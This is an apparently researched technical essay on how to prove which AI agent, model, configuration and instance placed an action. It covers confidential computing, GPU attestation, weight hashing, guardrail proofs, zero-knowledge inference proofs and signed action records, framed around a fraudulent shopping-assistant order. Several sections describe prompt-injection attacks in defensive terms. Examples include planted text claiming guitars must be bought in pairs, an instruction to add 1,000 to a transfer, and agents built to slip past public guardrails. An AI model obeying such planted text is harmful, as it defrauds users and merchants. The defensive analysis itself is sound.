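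With Intel TDX, the virtual machine gets a report from a protected module on the host and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, an isolated program outside the virtual machine. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which is itself signed with the processor's Provisioning Certification Key. The virtual machine can then send the signed report, called a quote, to a verifier, which checks the signatures against Intel's certificates.

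The isolation doesn't protect an agent from software or people inside the same virtual machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and take full control of it. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore measures the application separately and gives it its secret keys only if it passes that check. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. EnclaveX does not try to prevent secrets from leaking through side effects such as timing, or the host from switching the machine off.

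Designers can also isolate only part of a single application, as Intel's older SGX technology does. This leaves less code to trust, but developers often have to adapt the software. A confidential virtual machine can run an existing agent unchanged, but it includes an entire operating system, and a flaw anywhere in that system could compromise the agent.

Even this larger boundary seldom contains everything an agent uses. An agent may keep its long-term memory in a separate database, use tools on other companies' servers and hand tasks to other agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, warns that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest. A merchant who checks the shopping assistant's quote, for example, learns nothing about the price-comparison service the assistant consulted. The survey finds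 no established system that covers an agent from end to end.

Confidential computing, the underlying technology, is still spreading quickly. Forough and his co-authors cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organizations were using it in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

### Checking the GPU as well

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. A confidential virtual machine on the main processor can't protect a model's weights once it has copied them to an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that also protects the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the two chips.

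Each GPU also has its own attestation procedure. Schambach and colleagues describe it for NVIDIA's Hopper generation:

1. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with its measurements and signs the report. It creates the signing key each time it starts, and a permanent key in the chip signs that key.
3. The verifier checks the certificates for both keys and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
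4. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

If everything matches, the verifier has confirmed that the GPU is genuine, that it is in confidential mode and that its firmware is in an approved state. It hasn't yet confirmed which model the GPU is running, because measuring the weights is a separate step.

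The verifier must also check that the GPU's report and the main processor's quote come from the same server. Suppose a dishonest operator runs the agent on a server whose GPU isn't in confidential mode, but owns another GPU that is. The operator could send the server's genuine quote with the second GPU's genuine report, and each would pass on its own. Lundblade and colleagues warn that when any device with several parts sends its reports side by side, an attacker can replace a bad report with a good one from elsewhere. They recommend placing one signed report inside the other, so that the outer signature covers both.

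*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the processor's and GPU's reports through their nonces. The GPU's nonce must be calculated by a fixed method from the values used for the processor's nonce, such as the verifier's random number and a hash of the public key for the current connection. The verifier repeats the calculation and rejects a report that answers a different challenge. This rules out old reports, but chips in different servers can answer the same challenge. The verifier therefore also relies on the measured software inside the virtual machine to set up an encrypted link with the GPU that produced the report.

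Large AI servers often hold eight GPUs. Under this framework, each GPU must produce its own report, and the whole server fails attestation if any GPU fails.

### What the protection costs

If confidential mode made models much slower, few companies would use it for agents. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown and published their results in June 2026. They used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. They ran each test twice with the same model files, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once with both protections off.

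| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs running a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs running the same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs training a model | 10–13% |
| Poorly configured software, or long prompts with short replies | 30–40% |

Confidential mode does not slow the calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the processor encrypts each instruction it sends to the GPU. Sending one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. In a simplified test that sent 181 pieces of work separately, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software sent the pieces in one bundle, the step took only 4% longer. Traffic between GPUs also needs encryption, which accounts for the larger slowdown in training.

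Asad and Grunseid regard the 30–40% losses as avoidable. That seems right for badly configured software, but an agent may read a long web page and then issue a command of a few words, and an operator can't easily change that pattern of work. Protecting agents could therefore cause losses greater than the headline figure of 1–3%.

Schambach and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns on an older NVIDIA GPU, the H200. They ran a model with 8 billion parameters on prompts and replies of 128 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text). Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens per second by 35.0% to 62.8%, with the smallest reduction when the server handled 64 requests at once. The time before the first token rose by 11.2% to 38.3%. The GPU, model and software all differed from those in the Blackwell tests, so the results don't show how much the newer hardware helped.

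The Blackwell study didn't measure how long attestation takes, but the EnclaveX researchers did. They ran the process 100 times on the H200 server, from the moment the virtual machine began collecting evidence until it received the result. Attesting the processor and GPU together took 1.1611 seconds on average. Attesting the application took another 0.0147 seconds, for a total of about 1.18 seconds. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds for the application, which is more than 100 timings with that average could produce, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

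These timings are probably low. The verifier ran on the same computer as the virtual machine, so no messages had to cross a network, and Intel's certificates were already stored there. The processor was a pre-production model whose quotes Intel's checking software couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped that check. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognize, and the test application was a program that did nothing.

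A customer would hardly notice one attestation per purchase, even if it took several times longer than measured. Attesting before every action would be harder to justify, because an agent that took 100 actions would spend about two minutes on attestation at the measured speed. Operators are therefore likely to attest a machine once and reuse the result for a while, as in the passport model.

### After the launch

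Suppose the shopping assistant's virtual machine starts at 9:00 and passes every check. At 14:00 an attacker exploits a flaw in one of its programs and takes control. At 15:00 the assistant places the fraudulent order, and the merchant asks for a quote with a new nonce. The quote arrives with a valid signature and the right nonce, but its measurements describe the software that loaded at 9:00, so it doesn't reveal the attack.

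Spina and colleagues complain that current attestation practice usually checks a machine once, typically at start-up, and provides no assurance afterwards. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture narrows this gap by measuring programs as they start, even long after the machine has booted. It would catch an attacker who launched a new program, but it can miss one who changes a program already in memory. Fedorkow and his co-authors leave continuous checking of running programs out of their procedure because it would make the problem considerably larger.

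Spina and her co-authors propose a fuller answer. They work for MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, and for two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Their framework, which they released for public comment in May 2026, divides the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | When the system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware? | Signed reports from the processor and GPU, firmware versions, debug status | Mainly at launch |
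| Image | Is the loaded software what the operator declared? | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, packaged programs and model files | At launch and when packaged programs start or change |
| Runtime | Has the system changed or behaved unexpectedly since? | Changes to the kernel, new programs, outgoing network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

If any layer fails, the machine immediately stops being trusted. Unusual behaviour by an application can trigger an alert instead, so operators can learn what is normal before enforcing rules. A company could connect the result to SPIFFE and refuse to renew an agent's short-lived credentials after a failure.

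The checking program runs inside the protected area or right next to it and sends out only a signed verdict, because a thorough check of the kernel may involve gigabytes of memory. Sending that memory elsewhere every minute would be impractical and could expose private data. But because the program runs so close to the software it checks, an attacker who takes over the virtual machine may try to interfere with it. The framework allows the program to run at a higher privilege level than the rest of the virtual machine, which would make interference harder.

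Checking every 60 seconds also leaves time for harm. If an attacker takes over the assistant five seconds after one check and places the order 15 seconds later, the merchant receives it 40 seconds before the next check. That check's failure could still help the merchant stop the shipment if somebody tells the merchant about it.

According to the framework's paper, an attacker who keeps to the system's normal pattern of behaviour will go unnoticed. Certain changes to the kernel also escape the basic checks, and stolen data can leave through permitted connections.

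The first of these limits is especially serious for agents. Hostile text on a web page could cause a shopping assistant to order the wrong goods. The assistant would use the same programs and contact the same merchants as usual, so neither the kernel checks nor the record of network connections would reveal the attack. The framework might detect an attacker who broke into the assistant's software, but probably not one who used text to manipulate the assistant.

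### What the merchant has to trust

The chip maker has to build hardware that isolates programs properly, protect the keys, and issue certificates only for genuine chips. An agent that runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU depends on both companies to do this. The isolation can fail even when the companies are honest. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) cites research in which a malicious host used subtle leaks to learn about or influence protected programs.

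A merchant may also rely on another organization to check the hardware. Spina and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. The merchant's verifier can check certificates directly against the chip maker's root key, a cloud company can do some of the checking and issue a signed statement that the hardware passed, or the chip maker can run an online service that issues such statements. The framework doesn't rank these arrangements, but it requires each piece of evidence to show which one produced it. A merchant who suspects the cloud company needs this information because a statement from that company would give little assurance.

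A dishonest, careless or compromised verifier can make a forged quote look genuine. Birkholz and his co-authors suggest that a relying party can first ask the verifier to attest its own software, but someone then has to verify that attestation. The Trusted Computing Group says attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs results "in a place nobody checks". If attestation fails when nothing is wrong, an operator could end up scrapping AI hardware worth millions of dollars.

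The reference values determine which software counts as acceptable. For a shopping assistant, the deployer would probably supply many of them, even though the deployer may be the company the merchant is complaining about. The MITRE framework limits this power somewhat by having the platform's vendor set the values for the operating system and monitoring tools, which a customer's staff can't override. But the customer still defines what its own application should be, so a faulty assistant will pass attestation if the deployer has approved it.

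A hash also doesn't show the merchant what a program does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it leads to something like an independent audit or a published copy of the program. It recommends recording published programs in a *transparency log*, a public record that nobody can change without being detected. An investigator could use the log to find and examine the exact version of the assistant that placed the order, though the log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected it beforehand.

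## How weights and settings are tied to the proof

The merchant's verifier can now confirm that the shopping assistant ran on a genuine processor with approved software, but not which model was running. The processor measures a confidential virtual machine at launch, and Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that this measurement covers only the machine's initial state. The server program usually loads the weights from disk later. A fraudster could therefore start the approved program, have it load a different model, and still pass verification.

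### Hashing the weights

The usual remedy is for the measured program to take the next measurement itself. Imamura describes how this works for an open-source server that runs a secret model:

1. The machine measures the server program as it starts.
2. The server loads the weights and hashes them.
3. The server places the hash in a part of the quote that software inside the virtual machine may fill in.
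4. The hardware signs the quote, which now covers both the server program and the weights.
5. The verifier checks the server's measurement against the published program and compares the weight hash with the expected one.

The processor never examines the weights, so the merchant can trust the weight hash only because anyone can read the server's code and see that it hashes the model it runs. A fraudster could write a server that loads one model and reports the hash of another, but that server would have a different measurement and fail the last step.

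The server also has to hash the copy of the weights it will use. If it hashed the file on disk and then read it again to load the model, somebody who controlled the disk could swap the file between the two reads. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that hashes private data only after copying it into protected memory, and the same precaution works for weights.

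An ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, according to Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). They propose hashing on the GPU and arranging the hashes in a tree. The software splits the model into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. If a model has 1,024 blocks and one of them changes, the software only has to recalculate that block's hash and the ten above it. Part of this design was still a plan in 2025, because hardware attestation of the GPU's result depended on a future Intel feature.

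Duddu and He use a simpler system that hashes the model once at start-up and reuses the hash for every reply. This is safe as long as nobody can alter the weights in protected memory afterwards.

Phones can't easily do even that. The protected area on Arm devices typically has 10–32 MB of memory, far too little for a language model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, check for a watermark instead, a hidden pattern that the device maker trains into the model's layers. The protected area examines a few randomly chosen layers at a time. If a model has *n* layers, an attacker alters *t* of them and each round checks *k*, the chance that the attacker escapes *r* rounds is:

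**(C(n − t, k) / C(n, k))^r**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *n*. With 32 layers, four altered and four checked per round, the attacker escapes detection in one round 57% of the time, but in all of ten rounds only about 0.4% of the time. This suits a phone maker who wants to keep unauthorized models off its devices. It would give the merchant weaker evidence than a hash, which changes if even one weight does.

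### Measuring an agent in layers

Several companies may supply the parts of one agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial-compliance agent that combines an outside company's model, a fraud-scoring service and the enterprise's own adapter, a small file of extra weights that specializes a model for a task. The paper's system, Omega, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and hashes each agent's parts separately.

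| Layer | What Omega checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The processor, the GPU and the software that manages the agents | 8.3 s |
| Model | The weights | 15.6 s |
| Agent | The agent's code | 1.6 s |
| Input and output | What the user asked for and what the agent returned | About 0.2 s |

Omega takes the slow measurements once, hashing the model, the adapter and the agent's own policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory. When an agent finishes a task, Omega hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored hashes. The researchers call this *differential attestation*. By their timings, a first request would need about 26 seconds of attestation and later ones about 0.2 seconds.

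These figures come from a prototype on AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The prototype lacked the measured start-up and the hardware privilege levels that, in the full design, keep agents away from the software that measures them. Without those levels, a hijacked agent might be able to interfere with the stored hashes. The researchers estimate that adding the levels would slow agents by at most 0.03%. They tested the system's isolation less thoroughly than its performance, but they did check the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols. The check confirmed that a valid report must come from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

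### What the extra hashing costs

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) organizes its evidence around operations such as training a model, testing it or answering a prompt. For each operation, the quote covers hashes of the inputs and outputs. For a single reply, the hashed items are the prompt, the model, the reply and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units a model reads. For a conversation, the framework adds a hash of all the messages so far.

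A verifier can link quotes from different operations. Suppose a deployer fine-tunes a model, training it further on a particular kind of data, and uses it as a shopping assistant. The first quote contains the hashes of the original model, the training data and the new model. The second contains the hashes of the new model and its reply. Since the new model's hash appears in both, a merchant's verifier can trace the reply back to the original model and the training data.

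Training data needs a hash that doesn't depend on the order of the records, because a large dataset stays on disk and training software reads it in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order. The framework instead turns each record and its index number into a large number and multiplies these numbers together. The product is the same in any order, just as 3 × 5 × 7 equals 7 × 3 × 5, but replacing a record or moving it to a different index changes the product.

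The researchers tested the framework on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA H100, and ran each experiment five times. The table gives the average times for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 15 GB of weights. Both columns include Intel's TDX protection, so the difference between them is only the time added by hashing and attestation. For the benchmark and the fine-tuning, the software read the data from disk as needed.

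| Operation | Without the framework | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Answering 50 prompts in a session | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Taking MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Fine-tuning the model | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |

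One attested prompt took about three times as long as the ordinary run. The paper gives smaller percentages, such as 66% for this prompt, because it divides the extra time by the total attested time.

The extra time was almost the same for one prompt (28.8 seconds) as for 50 (29.2 seconds), because most of it was spent hashing the 15 GB of weights. Over the 50-prompt session, it averaged about 0.6 seconds per prompt. Proving which model is running would therefore add little time per prompt for a shopping assistant that stays loaded all day, but an operator who loads a model for one purchase and then shuts it down would face the full delay each time.

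### Which changes make a different agent

An agent's configuration is everything that shapes it apart from the weights, including its system prompt, adapters, tools, decoding settings and surrounding code. A change to any of these, or to the agent's memory, shows up in the evidence only if the system hashes the part that changed.

| Change | Hash of the base weights | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
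| The deployer rewrites the system prompt | Same | The prompt's hash changes |
| The deployer adds an adapter | Same | The adapter's hash appears, or a combined hash of model and adapter changes |
| The deployer quantizes the model | Different | A quote for the conversion can link the copy to the original |
| The deployer updates a tool inside the protected area | Same | The hash of the tool's code changes |
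| Another company updates a tool on its own server | Same | Nothing changes unless that server also provides evidence |
| The agent adds to its memory | Same | The hash of its history changes, if the system records one |

A hash can't show how important a change is. Removing a comma from the system prompt changes the prompt's hash just as completely as adding an instruction to use any saved card the agent can find. A quantized copy of the model has a completely different hash even if it answers almost every question the same way as the original.

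Separate hashes are more useful to the merchant than a single hash of everything, which would only show the verifier that the agent is unknown. With separate hashes, the verifier can see that an assistant has the usual model and tools but an unfamiliar prompt, and the merchant can ask the deployer about the prompt.

Memory is the hardest part to include. If it counted towards the agent's identity, the shopping assistant would become a different agent after every message. The two-part identifier that Chan and his co-authors proposed accommodates memory better. The weights, adapters and standard prompt could determine the shared part, while a hash of the conversation could be an attribute of the instance.

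Current systems leave some gaps. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't list decoding settings, which control how a model chooses each next word, among the things their quote for a reply covers, so the measured program would have to fix those settings itself. Tools on other companies' servers are a bigger gap. Bodea and colleagues list tool attestation as Omega's defence against tools with poisoned descriptions. They considered such attacks impossible by design, so they left them out of their experiments, which used simulated tools. In practice, the defence depends on every tool provider supplying evidence about its own server.

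### When the hashes match and the agent misbehaves

The assistant could place a fraudulent order even if every hash matched. Imamura traces this gap between a program's hash and its behaviour to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. Omega's designers state a related assumption, that a component they have validated behaves according to its measurement.

Their own experiments show how much an agent's behaviour can vary while its weights stay the same. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal conditions and 71.2% of the time after they planted hostile text in its context. In one attack, the planted text claimed that guitars must be bought in pairs, so that an agent asked to buy one would buy two. Attacks of this kind, which trick an agent into repeating a legitimate action, succeeded 90% of the time.

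Omega stopped all of them with a policy that allowed only one purchase. The policy engine runs outside the agent, so planted text can't cause it to make an exception. Omega also includes the policy's hash in its report. A merchant might well learn more from proof that an agent could make only one purchase than from proof of which model it used.

Policies also have limits. With the policy on, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call only 81% of the time, because blocking a bad action doesn't always get the agent back to its task. Some bad actions also look legitimate. When an attacker planted an instruction to add 1,000 to a money transfer, Omega's defence was to ask the user to confirm the payment.

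### Vouching for a secret model

Defenders of attestation can reply that someone can test a model and record the results against its hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1 inside trusted execution environments. The design publishes signed results in a public registry so that users can check that they are dealing with the model that was tested. Chantasantitam and colleagues can also bind a benchmark score to the hashes of the model and the test data.

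Companies often keep their weights secret, so the merchant can't repeat the test. Imamura's proposal, published in October 2026, deals with this by putting the test itself inside protected hardware. For a secret model it would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the weights to an auditing program that runs in a trusted execution environment. The program's code is public, although the weights are not.
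2. The program hashes the weights and runs an agreed test, such as a benchmark of resistance to hostile instructions.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links the weight hash, the test settings and the score.
4. Later, the server running the shopping assistant reports the hash of the weights it has loaded.
5. The merchant's verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the two hashes are the same.

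The merchant learns the score without seeing the weights or having to take the developer's word for it. The developer can reuse the statement for every copy of the model. If the chip maker later withdraws its approval of the hardware's security version, the developer has to run the test again.

Imamura identifies a serious weakness in this scheme, which is that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. He therefore advises relying parties to specify which tests they require. A single merchant has little power to do so, but a payment network or an insurer might have enough.

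The proposal also goes well beyond what has been implemented. Imamura's proof of concept ran a syntax check and a standard security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave. It didn't test a language model, which would need a confidential virtual machine with a GPU.

A test result also covers only what the test included. The score in Imamura's example applies to the weights, but the shopping assistant adds a prompt, tools and a memory, and the Omega experiments show how much an agent's context matters. A merchant would want a test of the whole combination, and every change of prompt might then require a new test. Even that result would describe only how the agent behaved during the test, so it could justify more confidence in an order but couldn't show that the order was honest.

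Nobody can guess billions of weights from their hash, but a system prompt may be a sentence or two, and someone who suspected what it said could hash likely versions and look for a match. Imamura therefore assumes that the secret is too unpredictable to guess. A system could meet that condition for short prompts by adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it.

### Attesting the guardrail instead

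Many agents use a model through another company's API, so their operators have no weight files to hash. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest the guardrail around the agent and do not measure the agent itself. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules.

The researchers, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, put an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program that all the agent's messages pass through. The hardware measures the wrapper but not the private agent that the developer then loads into it. When the agent replies, the wrapper obtains a signed statement containing its own measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. A user who has the wrapper's code can confirm that the reply passed through that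 guardrail.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and using GPT-5.1 through an API. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Creating each signed statement added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that could run the agent without protection. Most of the increase came from the larger memory the enclave needed. The protected server would still cost only about $140 a month.

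Jin and his co-authors warn that their method "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". In their tests, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent to get past it. The agent might also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave if it can run commands there, so the researchers suggest limiting the part of the agent that the developer keeps private to prompts that cannot execute as code.

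A guardrail could check, for example, that a cardholder had approved a purchase. Proof that the check ran would be more useful to the merchant than the model's name. But the merchant couldn't use that proof to recognize the agent later, because a developer can replace the agent and keep the same guardrail.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

All these methods depend on hardware makers or cloud companies. Cryptography offers another way to show which model produced a reply. The operator publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that, like a hash, ties the operator to those exact weights. The operator then attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this without revealing the weights.

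Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a coding assistant's entire run in 99.74 seconds, and checking that proof took 0.28 seconds.

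Proofs still add much more computing time than attestation. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the reply, whereas confidential mode on recent GPUs usually slows a model by a few percent. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The system also requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so an operator who wanted provable replies would have to serve a slightly different model.

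*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by revealing only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs take milliseconds to produce and about 12 milliseconds to check, but each is 3.4 MB, compared with 183 KB for zkLLM.

Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. He describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It has proved replies from a model with about 400 billion parameters, and each proof is about 18.8 MB. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the approach to commercial APIs, where the company commits to its hidden weights when it publishes the model.

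With such a proof, the merchant could learn which model wrote the order without trusting a chip. The proof wouldn't show that the model behaves well, and it wouldn't identify the agent, because anyone with the same weights could produce an equally valid proof on another machine.

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) tries to remove the first of these problems by giving each agent its own weights, calculated from its private key by a fixed formula. When the agent registers on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, it proves that its public key and weights came from the same private key. Each time the agent acts, it must sign with its key and prove that it used the registered weights, or the blockchain rejects the action. Suzuki ran an agent this way on a test network for 2.36 days, and the network rejected a substituted set of weights.

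The agent was a tiny, untrained network with 416 weights. A useful language model gets its weights from training on data, so an operator couldn't calculate them from a key in this way. The scheme also leaves the key on the operator's computer. In Suzuki's tests, agents with different keys behaved differently, but two agents with the same key behaved identically, so anyone who copied the key could reproduce the agent.

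## How one instance and its actions are singled out

Suppose the deployer runs a thousand copies of its shopping assistant, all with the same weights, system prompt and tools. Every copy produces the same measurements, because a hash depends only on the data that goes into it. The merchant's verifier could confirm that the fraudulent order came from an unaltered assistant on a genuine processor, but the merchant still wouldn't know which copy placed it. The nonce doesn't identify the copy either, because the verifier chooses a new one for each quote, and it shows only that the quote is new. A Chip ID might narrow the search to one server, which could be running hundreds of the copies.

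### A key for each copy

Each copy can create its own random secret key when it starts. The merchant then needs proof that the key belongs to a real copy of the assistant. A quote can supply this, because it has a field that software inside the TEE may fill in, the same one that can carry a hash of the weights. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes putting application data there as a standard pattern and gives Intel's SGX as an example. For a key, the steps are:

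1. The agent's program starts inside a TEE and creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. The program keeps the secret key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the quote.
3. The hardware signs the quote, which now covers both the program's measurement and the public key.
4. The verifier checks the quote and records that this public key belongs to a TEE running that program.
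5. When the agent places an order, the program signs it with the secret key. The merchant checks the signature with the public key.

The thousand copies would share one measurement, but each would have its own public key. If the fraudulent order were signed, the merchant could tell the deployer which key had signed it.

The quote doesn't show what the program does with its secret key afterwards. A badly written program might send the key to another machine, where anyone could use it, so the verifier has to recognize the measurement as that of a program that never releases the key. The signature also doesn't show why the agent placed the order. If hostile text on a web page has hijacked the assistant, the program will still sign the fraudulent order.

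### One server, many sessions

So far we have assumed that each copy has its own TEE. In practice, one program may serve hundreds of users at once, and if it has only one key, a signature identifies only the program.

A deployer could start a separate confidential virtual machine for every session, but this would be expensive for short sessions. Alternatively, one measured program could keep the sessions apart and use a different key for each. The hardware then protects the whole virtual machine from the outside, but only the program's code separates one session from another. A bug that mixed up two sessions could put a valid signature from one user's agent on another user's order.

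Sessions may also affect each other when they run on the same GPU. Chan and colleagues warn that programming errors or shortcuts such as approximate matrix multiplication could let one instance interfere with another's calculations. This would undermine the case for separate IDs, which assumes that sessions don't normally affect each other.

Sometimes even a session is too large a unit. If hostile text reaches the assistant at 14:00, its orders from that morning are probably fine. The same paper suggests that future identifiers might refer to an instance only as it operated between two given times.

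### Copies, branches and restarts

Chan and colleagues define an instance by its user and its history. A key is a number in a computer's memory, so it can stop matching the instance when somebody copies, stops or moves an agent. The middle column below applies their rules, and the right-hand column is inferred from how keys work.

| Event | What happens to the ID | What happens to a key in protected memory |
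|---|---|---|
| The agent's virtual machine moves to another server while running | The user and history are unchanged, so it is still the same instance | The key moves with the memory, but new quotes come from a different chip |
| A user reloads a saved session | The session keeps its old ID, or gets a new one that links to it | The key is gone if the program has stopped, unless the program saved it |
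| A user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions | Each branch has its own ID, with a link to the ancestor | Both branches use the same key unless the program creates another |
| Two programs load the same saved session and key | The copies are branches, so each needs its own ID | Both copies have the same key, and their signatures look alike |
| Software combines two instances into one | The composite gets a new ID that links to both | The composite needs a key of its own, since the originals may keep running |

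Saving keys causes the most trouble. If the program never saves its key, every restart creates an agent with no cryptographic link to the old one, and the merchant may be unable to find the assistant that placed last week's order. If the program saves the key, someone may be able to load it twice. The hardware can restrict which programs read the key, but two copies of the approved program could both read it.

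Composites, which combine several instances, are harder for a deployer to notice. Chan and colleagues describe software that takes two users' instances, has them debate a question and returns one answer to both users. A deployer that runs this software can give the composite an ID. But a user could combine replies from two of the deployer's instances on a home computer, and the deployer would see only two ordinary sessions.

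Links between ancestors and descendants have similar gaps, since a user can paste an old conversation into a new window. The deployer could look for such copies by comparing inputs across the user's sessions, but the paper describes this as invasive and suggests it may suit only high-stakes settings. In the paper's example of scam phone calls, the fraudster could avoid the links by choosing deployers that don't issue IDs, or by running the sub-agents without a deployer. The telephone company could then refuse service to agents without IDs, and a merchant could refuse large orders from them.

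A company that resells another company's AI system should pass on the supplier's ID or link to it. For example, if a company builds a shopping assistant on a supplier's system and does neither, a merchant can trace the assistant's orders only as far as the reseller.

### An experiment with action records

A merchant can tell from a signed order which copy of the agent sent it. The order doesn't show who authorized the purchase or what the agent did beforehand, so an investigator would also want the deployer's records. Sokolov calls such a record an *action evidence package*, a signed account of an action, who authorized it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome.

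The agent's own software writes the record, so if somebody secretly replaced the model, the software could still produce a complete and correctly signed record that named the old one. Sokolov compares the record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. He proposes joining the two by including a hash of the action's outcome in an attestation quote.

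Sokolov tested this on one workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up extended registers 0 to 3. Register 3 contained a stand-in for the model's measurement, a labelled hash that didn't come from a real model file. He wrote an artificial action record, hashed its outcome and combined the hash with a fresh nonce. The imitation TPM signed the result and the register values. In place of a full verifier, a small program checked the signature and the nonce, and compared the registers with values from a good start-up.

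| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left everything in order | Attested |
| B | Put a different hash in register 3, as if somebody had swapped the model | Contested, because the signature was valid but the registers didn't match |
| C | Reused the quote from case A to answer a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | Presented a forged outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected |

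Sokolov pairs each verdict on the platform with a separate verdict on the action, which can be authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate. The experiment produced three of the nine possible pairs, because the artificial record was authorized from the start. An ordinary log would miss Case B, in which the action is authorized but the platform is contested, because the log is clean even though the hardware evidence contradicts it.

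Sokolov lists five caveats:

- An imitation TPM offers no hardware protection, so the experiment can't support any claim about real machines.
- The checking program left out much of what a real verifier does, including checking the chip maker's endorsements.
- The action record was artificial and didn't come from an agent.
- The match between his verdicts and the result categories in two IETF drafts is provisional.
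- He tested only one way of reaching each verdict. Case C used an old nonce, for example, but no case used a lapsed endorsement, and case B changed a stand-in hash without measuring a real model.

Anyone who trusts hashes and signatures would expect the four verdicts. The experiment is useful because it shows that existing tools can combine an action record with a quote.

This method needs a new quote for every action. With an instance key, one quote can cover thousands of signed orders, which is much faster, but the quote may be hours old when the merchant sees it.

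### The same idea with a real verifier

In August 2026 Sokolov reported a second test, which he describes in an IETF draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026). This test used Veraison, an open-source verifier, but the TPM was still an imitation. Sokolov recorded the hash of the action's outcome in register 4. Veraison accepted the resulting quote and rejected both a quote for a different outcome and one with a single altered byte.

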